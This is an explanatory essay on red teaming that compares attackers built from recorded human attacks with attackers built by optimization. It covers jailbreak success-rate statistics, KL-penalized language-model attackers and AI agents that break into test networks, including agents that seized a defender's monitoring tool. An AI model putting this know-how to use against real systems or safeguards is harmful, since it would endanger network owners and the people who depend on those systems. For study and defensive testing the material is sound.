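# Red teaming with recorded human attacks and with optimized attackers

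## Two ways to build a test attacker

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's consent. The people who attack, or the programs they run, are the red team. The target is the system they attack and any defences around it. It might be an office network, a malware detector, a chatbot or a program that plays a board game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or ways to misuse a system. Such a group can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every system.

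OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the attacks, from automated red teaming, in which a program writes them. It also describes mixed methods, in which people write the first attacks and a program uses them to generate more.

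An automated attacker can be built from records of past human attacks or by optimization. A record-based attacker may replay those attacks word for word, or it may be a statistical model that produces new attacks resembling them. An optimized attacker comes from a search, or from training that rewards success against the target, so it may use attacks that no human has tried.

### Expected harm and worst weakness

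An owner can want a forecast from a red team: how much damage should we expect next year? The answer depends on the threat distribution, meaning how often real attackers will try each kind of attack. Write q(a) for the share of attacks that will use technique a, and r(a) for the chance that technique a breaks the target. The average risk is then

average risk = Σ q(a) · r(a),

with the sum running over all techniques. An owner can also want to know the worst weakness, however unlikely anyone is to find it:

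worst case = the largest r(a).

No q appears in the worst case. That makes it easier to define, and it is also why it cannot serve as a forecast.

Red teams usually publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack reaches its goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this rate is an estimate and means little until the tester states what it estimates. Readers nonetheless tend to take it as a measure of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a probabilistic threat model with three parts: a criterion of success, a distribution over the goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions under which attackers work, such as their resources and information. Without these, a rate of 65 percent describes only the batch of attacks that was tested. They exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence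 proof", where one bad example is enough and no rate is needed.

The standard for worst-case testing comes from computer security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the design, adapts to it and has no artificial limit on computing power. A static attack set, a fixed list of attacks that testers replay unchanged against every target, is a much weaker test. Its prompts typically worked against some earlier model when they were published, and a developer can block a known list without blocking much else.

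The average and the worst case move closer together when attackers can retry freely. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are ways to get a language model to do what its developer forbids. One method had scored 89 percent and the other 31 percent on the same model. But the first method had 392 sampled answers per request and needed only one of them to comply, while the second had a single answer. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392. In their own experiment, they took 160 requests from another study and sampled 50 answers to each, with increased randomness and no jailbreak. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88 percent, under a slightly different judge. A tester therefore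 has to say whether a figure is an average per attempt or per determined attacker, because the first can be low while the second is close to the worst case.

A test with no failures is harder to interpret than one with failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence against it. If the candidate rates are one in 100 and one in 200, 458 prompts without a failure cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. These calculations assume that the test prompts represent what the system will meet in use, and a record-based attacker is meant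 to satisfy that assumption.

Kaur's analysis also applies to stronger attackers. If an attacker breaks unsafe systems 90 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at the one-in-1,000 rate. An attacker that breaks both safe and unsafe systems 90 percent of the time has the same headline success rate, but its failure is no evidence that a system is safe. This is a real concern with optimized attackers, because if one breaks every system, its results can't help an owner choose which of two systems to deploy.

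### The two formulas

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action. Building either kind of attacker means choosing a policy π, and the two kinds differ in what the policy is chosen to maximize.

For the record-based attacker, the builder has a list of recorded attacks a₁, a₂, …, a_N and chooses the policy that makes this list most likely:

maximize Σ log π(aᵢ), summed over the N records.

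If an attack is one choice from a short list of techniques, the solution is to match each technique's share of the records, so a technique that makes up 30 percent of them gets a probability of 30 percent. If an attack has many steps, the builder also adds up the log probabilities over the steps, each conditional on the attacker's situation at that step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe this as maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's whole course of action and note that language models learn to predict text the same way.

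For the optimized attacker, the builder chooses the policy with the highest expected success:

maximize Σ π(a) · r(a), summed over all techniques.

A record-based attacker stays the same whatever system it faces, unless someone collects new records, because the first formula doesn't include the target. The second formula doesn't include the records, so whether any human would do the same has no effect on what an optimized attacker does.

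The second formula also has an extreme solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest reward, or spreads it over those actions if several tie. They stress that the optimum would be the same even with perfect exploration and a flawless reward, because nothing in the objective rewards variety. In practice, this produces attackers that repeat themselves.

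### Four techniques

Suppose the records of past attacks on a system contain techniques A, B and C, and a fourth technique, D, exists but isn't in the records.

| Technique | Share of the records | Success against the target | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| D | 0% | 90% | 0 |

A tester who imitates the recorded attacks correctly calculates a success rate of 4.1 percent, and one who optimizes correctly calculates 90 percent if the search is good enough to find D.

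If a tenth of next year's attackers use D and the rest keep to the old proportions, the true rate will be 0.9 × 4.1 + 0.1 × 90, or 12.7 percent. The imitator's forecast of 4.1 percent is then too low by a factor of about three, and the optimizer's forecast of 90 percent is too high by a factor of about seven. The imitator's forecast stays closer to the true rate until half of all attacks use D.

The ranking is different for deciding what to repair. Going by the records, the owner would fix C first because it contributes most, which would remove about 1.8 of next year's 12.7 points. Fixing D would remove 9, but a record-based test would show no improvement because it doesn't include D.

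How much D matters depends on why it is missing from the recorded attacks. It may be that nobody has thought of it yet, in which case one blog post could change the threat distribution in a week. It may take skill, money or thousands of queries that real attackers can't spare, in which case the optimizer has found a real but unimportant weakness. Or attackers may already be using D without defenders noticing, since the log contains only attacks that somebody detected. The success figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

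### Paying the attacker to stay close to the records

A natural compromise is to reward success but charge the attacker for straying from human behaviour. Let p be the human policy, for instance the shares in the records. The mixed objective is

maximize Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π‖p),

where KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/p(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto actions that p makes rare. The number β sets the price. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives this same objective as the usual one for a program that writes attack prompts, with an ordinary pretrained language model in the place of p.

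The solution has a closed form, which Korbak and colleagues state as

π*(a) = p(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(a) and put the result back into the objective. Everything cancels except β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term is fixed and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to work on language models, which largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating: p is the prior belief about what to do, and the reward is the evidence.

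With a very large β the attacker copies the records, and with a very small one it uses the most successful technique, provided that the records give that technique some probability. If p(D) is zero, the product is zero for any reward and any β, so D never appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that the penalty rules out any output to which the reference policy gives probability zero. Allowing more attempts doesn't change this. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derived the best policy for a learner that needs only one success in k tries. It has the same form with a different effective β, so p is still a factor and D is still excluded. In the example, with β at 0.1 and D absent from the records, the mixed attacker uses A 35 percent of the time, B 26 percent and C 39 percent, and it succeeds 9.4 percent of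 the time.

Give D a recorded share of 0.1 percent, taken from A, and the picture changes completely. The four unnormalized weights are:

- A: 0.599 × exp(0.1) = 0.66
- B: 0.3 × exp(0.5) = 0.49
- C: 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74
- D: 0.001 × exp(9) = 8.10

They add up to 10.0, so D now takes about 81 percent of the attacks. How far it rises depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of D | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
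| 1 | 0.24% | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 90% |

A β of 0.2 would have come close to next year's 12.7 percent, but only by luck. Someone who just wants fluent attack prompts can adjust β until the output looks right, but a forecast needs separate evidence for β, because there it represents how strongly real attackers respond to what works. That evidence could be, for example, how fast attackers moved to better techniques in the past.

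The result is just as sensitive to the recorded share. If that share is 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, with β at 0.1, D reaches only 30 percent. Even if attackers use D 0.1 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 independent records contain no example of it, in which case the mixed attacker would never use D. Builders can avoid exact zeros by giving every conceivable action a small probability, roughly as a language model does, but the result then depends on their guess at that probability.

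### Estimating what the records leave out

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample by looking at the sample alone. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on a collaboration with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will be of a type not yet on record is

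(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of records).

Suppose an owner has 1,000 records: 600 of type A, 300 of type B, 88 of type C, and twelve of types that occurred once each. The estimated chance that the next record will be of a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. If the owner removes one record at random, its type will be missing from the other 999 exactly when it is one of those twelve, which happens 1.2 percent of the time.

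The estimate is imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at between 0.608 and 0.618 divided by the number of records. For 1,000 records, this means a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. A guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, is looser. At 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of 16 points with 1,000 records and 1.6 points with 100,000.

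Software testers already use the idea. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and the tester as an ecologist. If a campaign has found no error, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will reveal one. This bound applies only to inputs from the same generator, so it doesn't cover inputs a criminal would write.

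The method fails for attackers because it assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution that never changes. In the four-technique example, 1,000 records divide into 600, 300 and 100, and no type occurs just once, so the estimate is zero, while the true figure for next year is 10 percent. A million records from the same year would not have helped, because D was absent from that year. Attackers change their techniques when an owner closes the hole they were using or when somebody publishes a tool. They also copy each other, so their attacks are not independent. *STADS* (2018) describes a related difficulty in fuzzing, the automatic testing of software with masses of generated inputs. Fuzzers that learn from the program's responses introduce an "adaptive bias", and new species can arrive in sudden surges. People who learn from a target's responses probably cause much the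 same problems.

The answer also depends on what counts as a type. If an analyst sorts attacks into a few broad classes, hardly any will be singletons, but if every change of wording counts as a new type, nearly all will be. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure that holds whenever testing stops, and compares it with Good–Turing bounds. The bound held under several definitions of novelty, including one under which a failure is new if its description is not similar enough to any earlier one. A tester still has to pick a definition that matches what the owner could defend against.

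### Attacks with many steps

Many attacks involve a series of choices, each of which depends on what the last one turned up. An intruder might get a foothold, look around, find a password and move to the next machine. Imitation is especially weak on such tasks. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator breaks this assumption because its own actions decide which situations it meets next. Its errors compound, and Ross and Bagnell's bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) states that an imitator with an error rate of ε per step can lose on the order of ε · H² over H steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits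 of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the imitator's inability to recover after a mistake.

Suppose an imitator goes wrong at 2 percent of steps and is lost from then on, because the records contain nobody in the position it has reached. On average, it is lost for about one step in a ten-step attack and 3.7 steps in a twenty-step attack, nearly four times as many for twice the length. The chance of finishing without a mistake falls from 82 percent to 67 percent. A lost imitator makes the target look safer than it is against the people the imitator copies. A replayed script has a cruder version of this problem because it cannot react at all when the target answers differently from the system in the log.

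Researchers disagree about how bad this has to be. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even one that can ask the expert questions along the way. Foster and colleagues show that the loss from imitation by the logarithmic formula above does not grow with length at all if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a single model capable of representing the expert handles every step, and the total payoff stays bounded. An attack scored only on whether it succeeds at the end meets the payoff condition. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

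Those experts were programs, though, and behaved more regularly than any population of human attackers. For experts who act with some randomness, Foster and colleagues find that the number of recordings an imitator needs can still grow with the square of the task's length when every step carries its own reward. Records of criminals combine many people with different habits, and often include only fragments of what each one did. It seems safer to expect errors to compound somewhat in long attacks and to check for this, for example by comparing how far the imitator gets with how far the recorded people got.

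An optimized attacker that trains against the live target can learn to recover from its own mistakes, because it encounters their consequences during training. But it needs a target that it can attack repeatedly.

### Attackers that have already read about attacks

The two types, though distinct in principle, usually overlap in current AI red teaming because most automatic attackers are language models. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards them for an attack. Some of that writing describes tricks, scams and arguments that worked on people or on earlier machines.

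In an early DeepMind experiment, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a one-line prompt to ask a pretrained model for a list of questions to ask someone. They gave it no recorded attacks and no reward. They put half a million of the resulting questions to a chatbot, and a classifier judged 3.7 percent of the replies, about 18,000, offensive. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's replies were offensive and applying a divergence penalty of the kind described above. With the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of the replies were offensive, but 78 percent of the questions contained the same word.

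As is typical, the p in that penalty was the distribution of questions a language model tends to write, and it did not reflect how often criminals or pranksters try each technique. Such a penalty keeps an attacker's prompts readable, but people can easily mistake readable prompts for realistic ones. Some developers first train an attacker on recorded human attacks and then by reward, which brings p closer to the threat distribution.

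Starting from a language model also limits what the optimizer is likely to find. Matrenok and colleagues summarize recent evidence, mostly from mathematics and programming, that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favor solutions it could already produce, and only sometimes uncovers rare ones. If the same is true of attacks, a language model trained to attack mostly picks the best from a human repertoire. The search attacker that Nasr and colleagues built also relies on a language model. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best attacks of each round and varies them, and the language model suggests the variations. Optimizers that don't use a language model to suggest attacks work on individual characters or on a model's internal numbers, and tend to produce strings that no person would type.

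Recorded human attacks are also the product of optimization, because attackers try things, keep what works and pass it on. A collection of successful jailbreaks has therefore been optimized against whatever model was current at the time, and replaying it against a new model tests how well those attacks transfer.

The two kinds of attacker are still not interchangeable, even though both draw on human text. Perez and colleagues compared their program's questions with those of paid human adversaries from an earlier study. At the strongest of the three penalties they tried, the trained program's questions were about as difficult and as varied as the people's. But 36 percent of the people's questions were offensive, against at most 19 percent from any of the trained attackers and 2.3 percent from the untrained one. The people provoked the chatbot by being rude to it much more often than the program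 did, while the program found polite questions that also provoked it.

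## Computer networks: replaying known hacker groups and searching for new routes

Network defenders use the term "adversary emulation" for a test with a record-based attacker. The red team picks a known hacker group and attacks the target the way that group attacked its victims.

### From incident report to emulation plan

Most of this work relies on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques that MITRE, a US non-profit, introduced in 2015. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are an intruder's aims at different stages, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Each tactic includes several techniques, many of which have more specific sub-techniques.

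An emulation starts from an investigators' published report on a real break-in. An analyst matches each action the intruders took to an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. For example, the analyst records the use of a malicious script as "Command and Scripting Interpreter". MITRE keeps a page for each known group that lists the group's entries. To write an emulation plan, a planner selects entries from that page, puts them in a plausible order and works out how to carry them out on the target. MITRE also publishes detailed emulation plans.

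Each stage loses some information. Coding the reports also introduces errors. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that extracts techniques from reports with an F1 score of 82 percent, a measure that combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the techniques present that it finds. Reports also tend to leave out failed attempts and detours, so the planner has to guess at them.

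People can carry out the plan by hand or use Caldera, MITRE's automated emulation tool. Caldera carries out the steps that follow once an intruder has gained initial access. It chooses each action based on what it has found so far, because the passwords and machines it will find can't be known in advance. An operator still has to configure the attacker's profile manually, as *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attack paths with language models, notes.

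One of MITRE's 2025 scenarios followed Scattered Spider, a criminal group that relies heavily on deceiving employees. According to Sophos, a security company whose product went through the test, MITRE's team used social engineering to steal credentials, got around multi-factor authentication and installed remote access tools. It then targeted cloud resources to gain footholds and reach sensitive data. The simulated company had Windows and Linux machines and an Amazon cloud account. Plans vary considerably in size, and MITRE's 2024 scenarios used 14 techniques for North Korean hackers, 16 for the ransomware group CL0P and 31 for LockBit, another ransomware group.

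### MITRE's product evaluations

MITRE runs these scenarios every year against commercial products that detect intrusions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), a team of 12 to 15 people picks one or more real adversaries from the catalogue, simulates their attacks with Caldera, and records what each product detects and how often it raises a false alarm. Because the adversaries change every year, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as a trend.

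The 2025 round had a second scenario, based on the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda. MITRE (2025) included attacks on cloud infrastructure for the first time, as well as reconnaissance, in which an intruder gathers information about a victim. It gave more weight than before to blocking the attack and to alerts that an analyst could act on. MITRE split the scenarios into small steps and reported how many each product detected with useful detail, and for how many it identified the exact technique. MITRE does not rank the products.

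Vendors fill that gap themselves. Sophos reported actionable alerts for 100 percent of the sub-steps in 2025, and SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) found several other companies advertising perfect scores in particular categories. After the previous round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had warned that a vendor with a perfect score was probably showing selected results, using settings too aggressive for normal work, or treating the test as a contest. MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop that some products in the 2024 round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, which gives some support to her suspicion about aggressive settings.

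The test also resembles a static attack set, since every vendor faces the same scenario and MITRE published outlines of both 2025 scenarios before the results. Clancy regards preparation as part of the test's purpose, because vendors improve their products for it. That may well be good for customers, but it means a product's score shows how well it handles an attack its makers had reason to expect.

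The programme had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew before the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Clancy conceded that MITRE might have made the test too hard. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater", saying companies were spending heavily on publicity and getting little real security from it.

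MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 and promised a single scoring framework for the 2026 round, with no vendor-controlled results. At least one company, Field Effect (2026), has announced that it will participate. SE Labs, a British testing firm, has started a rival programme called PIVOT with CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others, and plans to publish results in January 2027. Its testers also impersonate known hacking groups, so the vendors that moved there will still be tested by the same method.

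### What the records contain

Replaying one group's attacks shows how well a defence works against that group, but estimating the threat distribution requires data on intruders in general. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense collects anonymous reports, called sightings, of techniques that its contributors have detected. Its second collection holds over 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023.

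According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results*, the 15 most common techniques account for 82 percent of the sightings. That is an average of about 87,000 sightings for each of the 15, compared with 1,800 for each of the other 158 techniques in the data. The other 28 of the catalogue's 201 core techniques for company networks never appear.

This concentration comes partly from the way MITRE drew its categories. The most common technique, Command and Scripting Interpreter, covers a very wide range of things an intruder might do with a script. Two attacks under this heading may have little in common, and a defender can't fix the technique as they would a software flaw. Sightings also count uses of a technique whether or not they did any harm, so they help to estimate q in the average-risk formula but not r.

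The ranking is not very stable either. Seven of the top 15 techniques in the first collection were missing from the top 15 in the second, including Scheduled Task/Job, which had ranked first. It's hard to know how much of this reflects a change in attackers' behavior, because the second collection was larger and had nearly twice as many distinct techniques. A change in who was reporting could have produced much of the turnover. Most of the sightings came from Windows machines, and the manufacturing sector supplied twice as many as any other sector.

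Other sources also show that records of attacks depend on what the observer watches. Red Canary, a company that monitors customers' networks for intrusions, writes that unexpected techniques rarely reach even its top 30, and that when one does, it is almost always because the company has started watching a new kind of technology. Its figures for cloud attacks rose as it invested in cloud security. Patrol records of poaching are limited in the same way, because rangers find snares only where they walk.

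Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 major industry sources and found that 36 percent of the catalogue's techniques and 85 percent of its sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Firms that manage clients' security or respond to incidents reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automatic sensors or public information. Valid Accounts, meaning the use of a genuine login, dominates Cyentia's results but isn't in the Center's top 15. A plausible explanation is that the use of a stolen password looks like ordinary work in sensor data, and only an investigator who reconstructs the whole intrusion recognizes it.

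The records therefore include only intrusions that someone detected and published. They are also old by the time a defender can use them, since someone first has to notice, investigate and report each intrusion. Anyone who plans from the second sightings collection in late 2026 is using evidence more than three years old.

### Attackers trained in simulated networks

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train an attacker that doesn't depend on recorded attacks. Trial and error on a working network would be slow and dangerous, so they use simulated networks known as gyms. Two well-known gyms are CyberBattleSim, from Microsoft, and CybORG, from Australian defence research. In a gym, the attacker repeatedly observes the state of the network, picks an action and receives a reward.

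In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward*, Goel, Neumann and colleagues (2023) model Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions, as a map of computers and accounts connected by arrows. An arrow from one to another means that an intruder who controls the first may be able to take over the second. The attacker starts at an ordinary account and tries to reach a domain administrator account, which has the highest privileges.

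- The state is a list of all the routes on a simplified map, each with a mark for "succeeded", "failed" or "not yet tried".
- An action is an attempt on one untried route that starts from a point the attacker already controls.
- The reward is 1 for reaching the administrator undetected, and 0 otherwise.

Each arrow has three probabilities, for success, failure and detection. An attacker can try something else after a failure, but detection ends the attack, so the order of attempts matters. Suppose two routes lead directly to the administrator. The first succeeds 50 percent of the time, fails 10 percent and is detected 40 percent. The second succeeds 40 percent of the time, fails 50 percent and is detected 10 percent. An attacker who starts with the first route and tries the second if it fails succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 54 percent. Starting with the second gives 0.4 + 0.5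 × 0.5, or 65 percent. The better plan starts with the route that is less likely to succeed, and a program can learn this from rewards alone.

Goel and colleagues trained their attacker against many versions of the network at once while a second program looked for the best permissions to revoke. On a simulated network of 1,000 computers, the best defence they found still let the attacker succeed 41 percent of the time. These results were only slightly better than those of an earlier method. The new attacker's success rate was 0.63 percent higher, and the new defence lowered the success rate by 1.76 percent. The new method's main advantage was that it could handle 4,000 computers, which was too many for the earlier one.

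These percentages are only as accurate as the probabilities on the arrows, which somebody has to supply. The attacker also can't use an arrow that is missing from the map. It may find a sequence that no intruder has tried, but only by combining moves the modeller already knew about. The mixed attacker in the four-technique example had the same limitation.

Few of these attackers have moved to real networks. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a simulated network, which is code that keeps track of states, from an emulated one, which consists of virtual machines running real software. A simulated exploit only has to follow the rules in the code, while an emulated one has to work on the software itself. Researchers call this difference the "reality gap", and the 2023 paper still treats deployment on real networks as a goal for the field. *AEGIS* mentions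 a tool called Lore that does execute attack paths with the help of reinforcement learning, but its operators have to integrate each new exploit by hand.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Language models offered a way around the reality gap, because they can already read documentation and type commands on ordinary machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested language models and human experts on the same live network, which belonged to the computer science department of a large research university and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, each received $2,000 and a student-level account. They had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

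Lin and colleagues built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which one language model supervises others that work in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submission. ARTEMIS adapts to what it finds, but it isn't an optimized attacker in the strict sense, because no one had trained it by rewarding successes against this network. The researchers ran it in two configurations for 16 hours and counted only the first ten hours. They scored every valid finding by its technical difficulty and severity.

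| Tester | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest person | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration came second overall. It would have been third by number of valid findings alone, but the scoring also counted technical complexity, and one person with 13 valid findings came fourth because theirs were simpler. Other agents did much worse. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled in the early stages.

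False alarms were ARTEMIS's clearest weakness. The ten people made 71 submissions, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two ARTEMIS configurations made 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned "200 OK". But the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a screen would have noticed at once.

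ARTEMIS's difficulty with graphical interfaces also made it miss a serious security hole. Eight of the ten people found that they could control Windows machines through a remote console that required no password. ARTEMIS found the console but struggled with its interface, submitted some minor configuration faults and moved on. The same limitation helped it with an old server-management page, whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load it. The people who tried gave up, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line by telling its software to ignore the problem.

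Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. With enough help it found all four, so it seems to have been able to exploit them but poor at choosing where to look. People also lost track of leads. One strong tester noted a promising directory server early on and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could assign a helper to each lead as it appeared.

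The differences among the human testers may be the most useful result for anyone choosing a red team. Together they found 49 vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A single attacker, human or automated, therefore gives a poor idea of how many ways in there are. Cost also matters, because cheaper attackers can run more often. The GPT-5 configuration cost about 18 dollars an hour, and the better one cost 59, which is close to what a human tester earns.

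The experiment has obvious gaps as evidence about real intruders. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The rules prohibited phishing and other social engineering, which excluded the method of entry Scattered Spider is best known for. The sample was too small for statistical tests. ARTEMIS was also less independent of human attackers than the ranking suggests, because Lin and colleagues designed its second version after comparing its approach with that of one of the strongest human participants on the same network.

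### AI attackers in 2026

Six months later, Balassone and colleagues tried to make one agent both imitate and adapt. They instructed Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five state-linked hacking groups, using the techniques listed on that group's ATT&CK page. They ran it ten times on each of two practice networks, where an AI defender had a 30-minute head start. All ten attacks on a fairly open company network succeeded, while all ten on a strictly segmented military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, whichever group the agent imitated.

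On the company network, between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques that the agents used appeared in the records of their assigned groups. The researchers had written the agents' instructions from the same records, so the figure partly reflects how closely the agents followed instructions. The groups' records also overlap, so an agent with no assigned identity would match part of each one. Every agent began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whatever its assigned identity. No agent used custom malware or covered its tracks, though several of the real groups do.

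In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agent took over the defender's own monitoring tool and used it to control other machines. None of the group records included this method. It worked well on this network because the tool still had preconfigured passwords and reached every computer. Agents told to imitate five different groups had converged on the method because it worked. This was a useful discovery for a test of the network, but it made the agents less accurate imitations of the groups.

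More recent tests gave agents an objective but no group to imitate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

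This is better evidence for new routes than anything from the gyms, because no modeller had set out the possible routes in advance. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they started from a better position than AISI intended.

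Tests on commercial products show the same rapid progress. The security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Likely attacks and last year's attacks

The argument for testing against recorded attackers is that no organization can defend against every possible scenario, so Center for Threat-Informed Defense staff ask which techniques it realistically needs to worry about. The sightings make that list look manageable. Suppose an intrusion took five steps, each drawn independently from the sightings. Each step would have an 18% chance of falling outside the top 15 techniques, so the chance of all five doing so would be 0.18⁵, or about one in 5,000. A defender who could reliably spot those 15 techniques would nearly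 always get at least one chance to stop the intruder.

In five years of real intrusions, Red Canary found at least one of its ten most common techniques in only 46 percent of detections, and at least one of the top 20 in 63 percent. Its list and unit of counting differ from the Center's, but the figures give reason not to treat steps as independent draws. An intruder who avoids one common technique may well avoid others, particularly if the common techniques are the ones that set off alarms.

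The usual objection to emulation is that it prepares defenders for past attacks. Gofman still thinks the basic idea is valuable but complained that MITRE's evaluations had become outdated and too focused on individual machines. Cloud attacks first appeared only in the seventh annual round, which supports this complaint. But attackers still use old methods, and a company that fails against a well-documented group has an urgent problem regardless of what a cleverer attacker might find.

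The reply is stronger now that an agent can search for new routes overnight for a few hundred dollars, and some real intruders use such agents too. When only a handful of experts could find an unrecorded route, a defender could reasonably expect most intruders to use familiar ones. AISI's results give defenders of well-protected networks less reason to expect this, but they don't show how often intruders will try to find new routes.

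Researchers could measure how well a defense based on older records would cover later attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published its anonymized sightings, so they could take the top 15 techniques from the first collection and calculate what share of the sightings in the second collection involved them. They would need to compare only organizations that contributed to both collections, to separate changes in attackers' habits from changes in reporting.

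## Wildlife poaching: attacker models fitted to patrol records and worst-case planning

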